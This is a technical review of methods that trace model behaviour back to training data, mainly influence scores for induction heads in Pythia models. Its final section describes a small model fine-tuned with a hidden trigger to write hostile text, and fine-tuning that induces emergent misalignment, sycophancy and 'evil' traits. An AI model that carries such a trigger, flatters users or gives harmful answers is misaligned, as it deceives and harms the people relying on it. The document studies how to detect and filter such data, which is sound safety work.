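Suppose an attention score is the product of a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 1. Suppose also that the loss depends only on this score, with a curvature of 1, and that a training example pushes the score up with a gradient of size 1. The score should then rise at a rate of 1. Treating the weights separately shifts the query weight at a rate of 1 and the key weight at a rate of 0.5. Either shift alone would produce the whole rise, so the estimated effect is 2, twice the correct value. Treating the weights jointly shifts them at rates of 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the correct effect of 1.

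Chen and colleagues therefore stack the query and key matrices into one matrix and fit EK-FAC to it. Both take the same activations as input, so they share one input matrix $A$, which is 128 × 128 in Pythia-14M. The matrix of output gradients $S$ is 64 × 64. Part of it contains the average products of query gradients with key gradients, which EK-FAC would discard if it treated the two matrices as separate blocks.

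This captures the link only partly, because $S$ pairs query and key gradients at the same position, whereas an attention head matches a query at one position with a key at another.

EK-FAC requires a layer whose output is a linear function of its weights. Stacking the query and key matrices meets this requirement, but multiplying them together does not, because the attention score is quadratic in the two matrices together.

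The value and output matrices each have their own block. The value matrix reads the stream at individual positions, while the output matrix receives a mixture of positions weighted by attention, so the two have different input statistics. The total for an induction head is

$$I_{\text{ind}}(z) = I_{QK}(z) + I_V(z) + I_O(z).$$

They argue that the remaining links between blocks are negligible once the query and key matrices share a block. This is less obvious than they suggest, because the head's output depends on the product of its value and output matrices, so the double counting in the example could occur there too.

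### Scoring while the head forms

The method differs from whole-model scoring in nearly every choice:

| | Grosse and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Log-probability of a completion | Performance of one head on a probe |
| Weights included | All MLP layers | One attention head |
| Stage of training | End of pretraining | Formation window |
| Texts scored | Usually 10 million or more, sampled from the corpus | All 0.8 to 1.2 million in the window |

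Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits, because the scores describe only small changes around the final weights. A gradient that Chen and colleagues derive for a simplified head shows how working inside the window helps. Let $\alpha_{tj}$ be the attention from position $t$ to position $j$, $x_j$ the activations at position $j$, $j^*$ the position the head should attend to, and $d_k$ the size of the head. The gradient of the log-attention to $j^*$ with respect to the query matrix is

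$$\nabla_{W_Q}\log\alpha_{tj^*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K\Big(x_{j^*}-\sum_j\alpha_{tj}x_j\Big)x_t^{\top}.$$

The bracket is the difference between $x_{j^*}$, the vector at the correct position, and the attention-weighted average over all positions. If the head puts 99 percent of its attention on $j^*$, the bracket is only 0.01 times the difference between $x_{j^*}$ and the average of the other positions. At 30 percent, it is 0.7 times that difference, so the gradient is about 70 times larger, all else being equal. Once a head attends mostly to the correct position, its gradient is therefore a weak signal of which texts could have taught it to do so.

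Scoring much earlier would not work well either. Until a previous-token head writes its labels, nothing at the correct position identifies that position as a match for the current token, so most of the probe's gradient should cancel out when averaged over many random sequences.

Inside the window, both heads partially work, so a small improvement in either one helps. For example, if the output is the product of two weights that are both 0.3, raising one by 0.1 adds 0.03, whereas if both were zero it would add nothing. But the score is still a linear extrapolation from one point. If both weights grow from 0.1 to 1 during training, their product rises by 0.99, while extrapolating from the start predicts a rise of only 0.18. The method can rank texts by how strongly they affect a half-formed head at that moment, but it does not reconstruct how the circuit formed.

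Scoring at a checkpoint where the loss is still falling fast also clearly violates the assumption that the weights minimise the training loss, on which the derivation depends. Scoring at the end of training has the same problem in milder form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that classical influence functions are theoretically ill-defined for neural networks and unstable in practice, especially at such mid-training checkpoints. It also predicts that an example's influence can change sign between stages of training, so a ranking from one checkpoint may be wrong for another.

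The response function that Bae and colleagues identified partly justifies the formula, because it gives the damped score a meaning wherever training stops. But this function keeps the model's other predictions close to their current values, whereas ordinary training changes them rapidly while the head is forming.

The choice of window has better support than the formula. Lee and colleagues found that giving extra weight to induction patterns just as the circuit started to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. Chen and colleagues also report that their highest-ranked texts stayed largely the same when they changed the random seed, which suggests the ranking is stable, though it could still be wrong.

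### Cost and the cross-head check

Scoring for Pythia-14M took 11.6 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. The cost rises with the size of the model:

| Model | A100 hours |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

Chen and colleagues describe running time as approximately linear in model size, but over the whole range it grows more slowly than that. OLMo-2-7B has about 500 times as many parameters as Pythia-14M and took 33 times as long. Restricting the calculation to one head avoids computing and storing gradients for most of the weights, but each text must still pass through the model, and the loss must still be backpropagated to the head. Each text is scored separately, so the work divides easily among processors. Retraining is the greater obstacle at this scale, and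 Chen and colleagues used it to test their rankings only in models of up to 160 million parameters.

The texts that score highest for one head could just be texts with large gradients throughout the model. As a check, the 100,000 highest-scoring texts for the chosen induction head in Pythia-14M were scored again for every other head in the model. The scores were largest for induction heads and roughly ten times smaller for most other heads.

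That gap alone does not show that the texts are specific to induction. A head that does no copying contributes little to the probe, so the probe's gradient for that head may be small. Every text, even a random one, would then score low on it. Scoring 100,000 random texts the same way would help show whether the gap is specific to these texts.

Their comparison of rankings avoids this difficulty because it depends on the order of the scores, not their size. The top texts for the three strongest induction heads overlapped heavily with one another but much less with those for three other heads. This is fairly good evidence that the method separates text relevant to induction from text that is merely hard to predict. However, the comparison is between estimates, so it cannot show that training a model on these texts strengthens the heads.

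### Effects that arrive through other heads

An induction head can improve because its own weights change or because its input improves. If $\theta_h$ are its weights and $\theta_u$ are the weights of the components that feed it, the effect of emphasising a text on the induction probe has two parts:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \underbrace{\nabla_h f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_h}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_u f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_u}{d\epsilon}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

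Mechanistic data attribution estimates only a training text's direct effect on the head being scored. Suppose the previous-token head writes its label with strength 0.5 and the induction head responds to labels with strength 0.2, so the combined signal is 0.1. A text that strengthens only the label by 0.1 raises the signal by 0.02, while a text that strengthens only the response by 0.02 raises it by 0.01. The first text raises the signal twice as much, but its score for the induction head is zero because it affects that head only through the label.

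Two experiments suggest that upstream effects can be substantial. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* trained small two-layer models on a copying task while holding parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start. The abrupt improvement normally took about 200,000 iterations. It took about 75,000 when the first layer's attention to the previous token and its copying of that token's label were both supplied. Supplying only the attention pattern made little difference.

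*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports a more direct case. Its experiment took a layer's output from 5,000 steps into training, which contained previous-token information, and inserted it into a randomly initialised model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The weights of those heads were untrained, so the whole rise came from better input. The rise is small compared with the score of 0.4 to 0.5 for a formed head in Pythia.

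Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They describe the score as a first-order approximation to a mechanism's origins, not a full account of how an effect travels through the network, and leave indirect effects to future work. The same formula could estimate the missing term if researchers kept the induction probe but took gradients for the previous-token head's weights instead. Reporting the two terms separately would avoid mixing effects, which is their objection to summing along the whole path, but the noise would remain.

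The previous-token head and the induction head were scored with separate probes, and the two scores cannot be added because the first measures a share of attention and the second a contribution to a logit. The previous-token probe also omits that head's value and output matrices, which write the previous-token label that the induction head uses. A training example that improved only this label would score zero for both heads.

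Another gap arises because the two heads were scored over different training steps. In Pythia-14M, texts were scored for their effect on the previous-token head over steps 0 to 1,199, and on the induction head over steps 1,000 to 1,999. Most of the texts that could have built the previous-token head were therefore left out of the induction head's ranking.

### Whether the probe favours repetitive text

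The highest-scoring texts for the induction head in Pythia-14M are repetitive. They include XML settings files with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database entries, and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". Chen and colleagues conclude that such seemingly worthless text acts as a catalyst for induction heads.

The probe's design makes repetitive text likely to rank at the top. The probe rewards copying a token that has already appeared, and a text scores highly when its own loss would push the head in the same direction. The gradient analysis also predicts high scores for texts with copy-like structure. The high ranking of repetitive text is therefore a sign that the calculation works, but it is weak evidence about what caused the head to form.

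They answer with two comparisons, both of which add selected texts to the training data and measure how fast the head forms. In one, the control set matched the selected texts in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area, and entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. The texts chosen by influence score had a stronger effect. This control is useful because choosing data by counting short repeats would take far less compute. But a text with several long repeated blocks can contain the same pairs and triples as one with scattered short repeats. Ranking texts by how much of each could be predicted from earlier repetition would give a stronger baseline.

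The other comparison used a probe that measures only whether the head attends to the right token. Texts selected with it were less effective than those selected with the full copying probe. The value and output matrices evidently carry information about which texts help, and selecting texts only for their effect on the matching step misses some of it.

Both comparisons use random tokens, in the probes and in the prefix-matching score that measures success. A probe made from natural text, such as a surname that recurs several paragraphs into a news report, might give high scores to quite different training examples. The results from larger models hint at this even with the existing probe. In OLMo 2, the top texts included tables of monthly figures, lists of similar search phrases and repeated templates with changing contents, which repeat structure as well as exact tokens.

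### When several heads do the same job

The method scores one head at a time, but models usually have several induction heads. In the two-layer model from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, removing any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy. The strongest head could solve about 98 percent of cases by itself, and the other seven together could do about as well without it. Three previous-token heads in the first layer provided input to these second-layer heads, with no one-to-one pairing.

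When the researchers trained the same model with only one second-layer head active, each head eventually learned the task, though more slowly than the full set did. Which head becomes strongest may depend partly on the random starting weights. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found that the heads that responded to previous-token information before training were also among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end. The training texts may therefore explain why the model acquired induction heads, but not why this particular head became one.

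Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They treat an individual head as a convenient way to study a mechanism that may have several implementations, and they interpret the overlap between the rankings for different induction heads as evidence that the same texts support all of those heads. That interpretation is reasonable for Pythia-14M, where the heads mostly strengthened or weakened together when the researchers changed the training data.

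Scoring examples by their effect on a single head is harder to defend for Pythia-160M, where one head's prefix-matching score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger and may have taken over its function. A text could help the model copy and still weaken the head researchers chose to study. For larger models, researchers would need to score the induction heads as a group, or at least check that a text that scores well on one head does not score badly on the others.

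## Retraining with influential examples removed or repeated

An influence ranking for one attention head predicts how more or less training on each text would affect that head. Chen and colleagues tested these predictions by rerunning part of the models' training with the highest-ranked texts removed or repeated. Removing the texts slowed the heads' formation and repeating them sped it up, as predicted. Chen and colleagues also concluded from these runs that induction heads cause in-context learning, but changing the training data affects too many components at once to establish that.

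### Removing or repeating the top tenth

For both heads in each of the four Pythia models, Chen and colleagues selected roughly the top tenth of the sequences they had scored. To remove a sequence, they left it in its batch but masked its gradient, so it could not change the weights. To repeat the selected sequences, they inserted a second copy of each at a chosen training step. In the control runs, they removed or repeated the same number of random sequences.

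| Model | Sequences repeated for the induction head | Inserted at step | Sequences repeated for the previous-token head | Inserted at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 900 | 100,000 | 500 |
| Pythia-31M | 120,000 | 800 | 110,000 | 800 |
| Pythia-70M | 100,000 | 700 | 80,000 | 600 |
| Pythia-160M | 100,000 | 600 | 70,000 | 500 |

For Pythia-160M, they removed fewer sequences than they repeated: 80,000 for the induction head and only 10,000 for the previous-token head.

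Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences per step, so 100,000 extra sequences amount to about 98 extra steps. A head might get stronger simply from this additional training, so the random control matters.

Every run kept Pythia's original settings, including the random seed and data order. Two runs therefore differ only in the chosen texts, which makes comparisons cleaner, but the results describe a single random start. A follow-up study of how best to insert texts tested 24 combinations and a baseline, with one run each. The check across random seeds covered the ranking of the texts and did not measure how much the retrained heads vary from seed to seed.

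### Rate of formation and final strength

Removing the top-ranked texts delayed or weakened both kinds of head, while removing random texts made almost no difference. Repeating the top-ranked texts made the heads form sooner than repeating random ones did. Chen and colleagues present most of these effects as training curves, but they report that no head's prefix-matching score in Pythia-14M changed by more than about 0.1. A fully formed head scores 0.4 to 0.5.

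The changes also affected the models' outputs. Ranking the retrained Pythia-14M models by how far the correct token's logit fell when the induction head was zeroed gave the same order as ranking them by prefix matching. Texts selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the other induction heads in that model.

In most cases, the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed the selected texts, repeated them or left the data alone, so the texts mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Chen and colleagues call these texts necessary for the circuit to develop, which is too strong if the heads eventually form without them. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that the heads would have formed later without these texts.

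They attribute this to steady accumulation. Many texts help the head form, and the top-ranked ones help more. In Pythia-14M, the top 10 percent of texts accounted for about half of the total positive influence. Suppose a head needs 1,000 units of useful training and an average step supplies one unit, half of it from the top tenth of texts. The head then forms after 1,000 steps. Removing the top tenth raises this to 2,000 steps, and doubling it lowers this to about 667, but the finished head is the same in each case. Real training is more complicated, partly because several weights have to grow together, but the example shows how a group of texts could supply half the useful training without determining whether the head forms.

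Two more experiments in Pythia-14M fit this account. In one, the induction head continued to develop even with 95 percent of the training sequences in its formation window masked. The remaining 51 or so sequences per step are still a lot of text, and most long documents repeat some names or phrases. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, may also have helped. It scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so masking 95 percent of a batch does not make the steps 95 percent smaller.

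In the other experiment, they replaced the high-ranking texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-ranking texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three sets worked better than random texts. The head's score rose abruptly within the window, but the top-ranked texts were spread evenly over it, so no unusual batch of data seems to have triggered the rise.

The even spread is expected, because Pythia's training data are shuffled and every block of 100 steps is a large random sample of the same corpus. The replacement experiment does not show that timing is unimportant, because it varied where the texts came from but always used them at the same point in training. Lee and colleagues varied the timing in their reweighting experiments and found that it mattered a great deal. The abrupt rise more likely comes from the circuit itself. Improving either head increases the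 benefit of improving the other, so growth speeds up even if the supply of useful text stays constant.

Removing a tenth of the texts also leaves plenty of repetition in the rest. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a more thorough removal, in which models with a billion parameters were trained with a loss that excluded every token a model could predict by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. These made up 31.7 percent of all tokens. Excluding them also changed the final result. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with one in the altered model, and accuracy at continuing repeated random strings fell by 66 percent.

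They also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5 percent of the random strings correctly, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the altered model. So the final strength of induction heads does depend on the training data. It depends on a kind of prediction that is useful in texts throughout the corpus, and no particular tenth of the texts is necessary.

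### Heads that trade places in Pythia-160M

The induction heads mostly moved together in Pythia-14M, but not all of them did in Pythia-160M. The head whose prefix-matching score fell by 0.26 stopped acting as an induction head. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have a pool of redundant heads and can redistribute the work among them, though they call this observation preliminary. Ablating all the induction heads together would measure their total effect on copying but would not explain why the work shifted between heads.

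In both Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the induction head's score also dropped early when they repeated the top texts, which they interpret as a sign of faster development. This is plausible, because in an ordinary run of Pythia-14M the score fluctuates and slips slightly after its peak, so a head that peaks sooner could also decline sooner. But if both a rise and a fall count as evidence of faster development, the head's score alone can't show whether development was faster. In Pythia-160M, the head may instead have been losing its role to other heads.

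### Training on synthetic versions of the influential texts

Chen and colleagues generated artificial texts with similar patterns to test whether the repetitive structure of the top-ranked settings files, LaTeX and program code was enough on its own. They took the 2,000 highest-ranked texts for Pythia-14M and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to describe the fixed template behind each one, ignoring its subject. This produced about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern that could generate any number of new examples.

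Researchers inserted synthetic texts into the training data of four Pythia models: 100,000 for the 14M model, 20,000 each for the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 for the 160M model. The table gives the induction head's score at the end of the training interval.

| Model | Source of the patterns | Score without synthetic texts | Score with synthetic texts | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
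| Pythia-31M | Pythia-14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

The 14M patterns produced modest gains of about 0.05 in four models, three of which had no part in selecting the patterns. If this result holds up, developers could use a very small model to find useful training data for a larger one. The baseline in this table had no extra texts, so some of the gain could come from additional training. The follow-up study on Pythia-14M did include random insertions.

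Patterns from Pythia-14M helped Pythia-160M more than Pythia-160M's own patterns. Chen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the same structures drive induction heads at every size. The difference is only 0.037 and may be partly due to chance. It could also reflect the score, which uses exact repeats of random tokens and might favour the patterns with the most literal repetition.

In Pythia-14M, inserting synthetic texts worked better than inserting natural high-ranking texts in quantities up to 50,000, but natural texts worked better at 100,000. The researchers suggest that the synthetic texts were not varied enough at that quantity. Natural texts always worked better when spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when inserted all at once, but the better schedule for synthetic texts depended on the quantity.

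Adding data that speeds up the formation of one mechanism might damage the rest of the model. To check, the researchers measured loss in three of the models on Wikipedia text and on the answers in PopQA, a set of factual questions. The loss curves for the models with added texts closely followed those of the ordinary models. This suggests that briefly adding such texts does little lasting harm, although models this small store few facts to begin with.

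A longer intervention did worsen performance on ordinary text. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the training of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The exercises were frequent at first and then tapered off, averaging about one for every four natural texts. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Part of the increase probably occurred because total computation was held fixed, so the exercises replaced some of the natural text.

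### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, and Chen and colleagues say their retraining provides direct causal evidence of the link. They measured in-context learning with a score close to the original one, the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50:

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - \operatorname{mean}(L_{0:50})$$

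A more negative score means the model benefits more from the preceding text. Removing the texts that ranked highest for the induction head slowed the head's development and worsened the score. Repeating those texts sped up the head's development and improved the score.

This shows that the texts affect both the head and the score, but they may affect each separately. Repetitive text can also strengthen the previous-token head, teach MLP layers to recognise file formats, and change how later layers use what the induction head copies. Any of these changes could improve predictions late in a document. The experiments by Chen and colleagues better support their concession that "latent confounders remain a possibility" than their claim that the formation of induction heads directly governs in-context learning.

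The score is also hard to interpret because it is a difference between two losses, late minus early. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.4 on early tokens and 4.0 on late ones, for a score of −0.4. If a change raises these losses to 4.7 and 4.1, the model is worse on both, but its score improves to −0.6. Olsson and colleagues saw this effect when they ablated heads. Removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, because copying from earlier text could recover predictions that the damaged model no longer made in other ways. The checks on general performance make this less likely for the runs with added texts, but they did not cover the runs with texts removed.

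The score also mostly measures copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, a closely related measure rose suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse in the model trained without credit for copying. When the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models did about equally well. So if training on repetitive text improves this score, the model may have become better at copying and little else.

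People often use "in-context learning" more broadly to mean picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", a word it cannot copy from the prompt. The same study tested 34 such tasks. The model trained to copy less averaged 19.5 percent accuracy, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1 percent, compared with the ordinary model's 15.1 percent. The experiment shows that the ability can develop without the usual sudden appearance of many induction heads. It does not prove that such learning needs no induction, because accuracy was low in both models and one strong induction head survived.

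### Evidence from ablating the heads

Ablation isolates the heads better because it leaves the rest of the trained weights unchanged. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the open model Llama-3-8B. They replaced each head's output with its average, and did the same to random heads in the same layers as a control. After seeing ten labelled examples, the model had to decide whether a string of letters followed a pattern, a task where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

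| Pattern | Intact model | Induction heads ablated | Induction attention blocked | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |

For the results in the fourth column, they left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This hurt performance nearly as much as ablating the heads, which suggests that the heads' importance came from their induction pattern. In InternLM2-20B, ablating induction heads also hurt performance more than ablating random heads, lowering accuracy on the repetition task from 88.1 to 73.4 percent rather than to 86.9 percent.

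The induction heads also contributed to performance on practical tasks. In Llama-3-8B, ten examples improved the model's ability to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Ablating the induction heads removed 63.8 percent of that improvement, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova note that their experiments cannot rule out other important mechanisms.

One such mechanism, the function-vector head, may explain part of their result. It produces a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Researchers find these heads by taking a head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserting it into prompts with shuffled answers, and checking whether the right answer becomes more likely. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models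 with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2 percent for both functions, but function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than about 90 percent of all heads. Ablating the strongest induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too.

When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but left the top function-vector heads intact, accuracy on tasks learned from examples in the prompt fell about as much as after random ablations, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still caused a large drop. This weakens the case that induction heads drive learning from examples. The blocked-attention results don't fully resolve this objection, because the blocking also prevented attention to the labels in the examples, which function-vector heads might need.

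For the loss-based measure, the pattern reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, ablating either type had little more effect than ablating random heads. Most of the model sizes that Chen and colleagues retrained are in this range, so the ablation evidence for their claim is weakest at those sizes. The effect could be small because other heads take over after an ablation.

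The retraining experiments focused on the first 2,000 steps, which also limits what they can show. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000, but function-vector heads emerged only around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, so induction may still be a step toward learning from examples, as Yin and Steinhardt speculate. However, function-vector heads also developed in the model from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that had few strong induction heads.

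Even plain copying depends on more than the induction head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how well small models completed repeated strings. Ablating the strongest induction head hurt Pythia-160M significantly more than ablating random heads. But in Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head itself. If repetitive text also trains that MLP layer, some of the improvement in copying would come from the layer.

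Sabry and Belz found more directly that stronger signs of induction need not improve learning from examples. In their two smaller models, training on copying exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers but hardly changed scores on standard few-shot tests. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item in a list. It also apparently relied more on its induction heads, since ablating the top ones lowered its average on these tasks by 19.5 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for the model trained on the copying exercises. The measurements were noisy, and in one small model, removing random heads improved the average by 17 percent.

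Ablating heads in a finished model cannot show that their formation caused the ability to develop, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers could combine retraining with ablation by training one model with the influential texts repeated and another without them, then ablating the induction heads in both. Suppose repeating the texts improves the in-context learning score by 0.10. If the models still differ by 0.07 after the ablation, most of the improvement does not depend on those heads. If the difference nearly vanishes, the improvement requires the heads, though the texts might still have acted by improving the heads' input. Copying only the induction heads' weights from the first model into the second would help separate these possibilities. Chen and colleagues report neither experiment, so their retraining supports the claim that the texts affect both the heads and the score, but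 it is still an assumption that the texts affect the score through the heads.

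## Tracing examples to concepts and features when no circuit is known

To score training texts for an attention head, Chen and colleagues needed a head that researchers had already found and a test of how well it works. Researchers have not mapped circuits for most behaviours that developers care about, such as flattering the user, giving dangerous advice or refusing a request. Two methods from 2026 use a substitute for the circuit. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by their effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scores them by their effect on a regression that predicts the behaviour. Either substitute can track a behaviour without being the mechanism that produces it.

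### Replacing a reply with a direction

An ordinary influence function starts from the log-probability of one particular reply. Kowal and colleagues object that no single reply can represent a trait such as sycophancy, which takes many forms, and that the scores favour texts sharing the reply's incidental wording. They therefore measure how strongly a concept is present in the model's activations. Let $a_\ell(x,\theta)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ on text $x$, and let $v$ be the concept's direction at that layer. The concept's strength is

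$$c_v(x,\theta) = v^{\top}a_\ell(x,\theta),$$

and it replaces the log-probability in the standard influence formula:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla c_v(x,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means that fitting example $z$ slightly better would strengthen the concept on text $x$. The published formula omits the minus sign, which reverses the ranking. The method needs a text $x$ on which to measure the concept. For this, Kowal and colleagues sampled replies from the fine-tuned model, had a language model grade them for the trait, and averaged the gradients over the highest-graded replies.

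The direction can come from a linear probe, which separates texts that show the concept from texts that don't. The main experiments used persona vectors, directions for character traits that Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted in 2025.

Activations at layer $\ell$ depend only on the weights up to that layer, so later weights contribute nothing to a score whose target is at layer $\ell$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction was at layer 16 of 32. If a training example changed how the upper half of the model uses the concept, without making the concept itself any stronger, that change would not add to the example's score.

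A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also serve as the target. An SAE converts the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number measures one feature. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that adding a feature's direction to the activations sometimes changes the model's behaviour.

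There is less evidence for using SAE features as targets than for using persona vectors. Chen and colleagues extended their head-level method to two SAE features in Pythia-70M. The top texts contained LaTeX-style mathematics for one feature and many line breaks for the other, which matched what the features respond to. They call this a qualitative sanity check and report no retraining for it.

Kowal and colleagues ran a small quantitative test with crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and help researchers compare versions of a model. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to write hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they chose features whose directions had changed in a way specific to this fine-tuning. Influence on these features separated the trigger examples from ordinary ones with an average precision of about 0.95,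 compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is a good result, but every target example contained the same trigger, which makes retrieval easier.

### Cheaper scores that leave out the weights

Kowal and colleagues derive three faster scores from the formula. They begin by ignoring curvature, which amounts to setting $H$ to the identity matrix. Let $J_x$ contain the response of the layer's activations on text $x$ to each weight, and $J_z$ the same for the training example. By the chain rule, the score becomes

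$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}\,\nabla_{a}L(z),$$

where $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations. The product $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ describes how far a change in the weights that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on the test text. Setting this product to the identity as well leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z).$$

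The second score, projection difference, uses a difference between activations instead of the gradient. It takes the concept's strength in the training data's reply to a prompt and subtracts its strength in the model's own reply to that prompt. The third, vector filter, uses only the concept's strength in the training data's reply.

Suppose the concept has a strength of 5.5 in one training reply and 4 in another, while the model's own replies to the same prompts have strengths of 5 and 1. Vector filter ranks the first example higher, but projection difference ranks the second higher, by 3 to 0.5, because the model's own reply to the first prompt already expresses the concept almost as strongly as the training reply does.

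Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with vector filter, 142 with projection difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time to estimate the curvature. The two fastest methods use only the original model, so developers can also apply them before fine-tuning.

However, the weights no longer appear in these scores. Treating $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ as the identity assumes that whatever the model learns from one text transfers perfectly to any other, when the amount of transfer is what an influence function is supposed to estimate. Kowal and colleagues call the fast scores first-order approximations to Concept Influence, but their own comparison suggests a looser relationship. The activation-based scores agreed better with one another than with ordinary influence functions, and they conclude that the two families measure fundamentally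 different notions of influence.

### Filtering and retraining

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow, flawed data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" or a "sycophancy" direction, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

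Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait, and Concept Influence did so more effectively than ordinary influence functions in both models. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the trait stronger than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset produced an "evil" score of about 1, and the selected examples produced a score roughly ten times higher. Unlike in the work of Grosse and colleagues, the influence scores were calculated from the attention weights alone, because this used less memory and worked about as well as including the MLP layers.

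The methods that need little compute were often competitive. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets. But vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the harmful examples are ordinary-looking sums with mistakes. These examples don't resemble the "evil" concept, so a method that only measures resemblance has little basis for identifying them.

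Kowal and colleagues also grouped the influential examples by the SAE features they activated, to see which subjects they shared. One test reply recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. For this reply, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence gave high ranks to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing groups by the Concept Influence ranking reduced the "evil" trait more than removing them by the influence-function ranking. The features came from a different model, Gemma, so they describe the training texts and not the mechanism inside Qwen.

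The simplest method, vector filter, did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent of the data that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when very little data was kept, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better than them when more than 10 percent of the data was kept.

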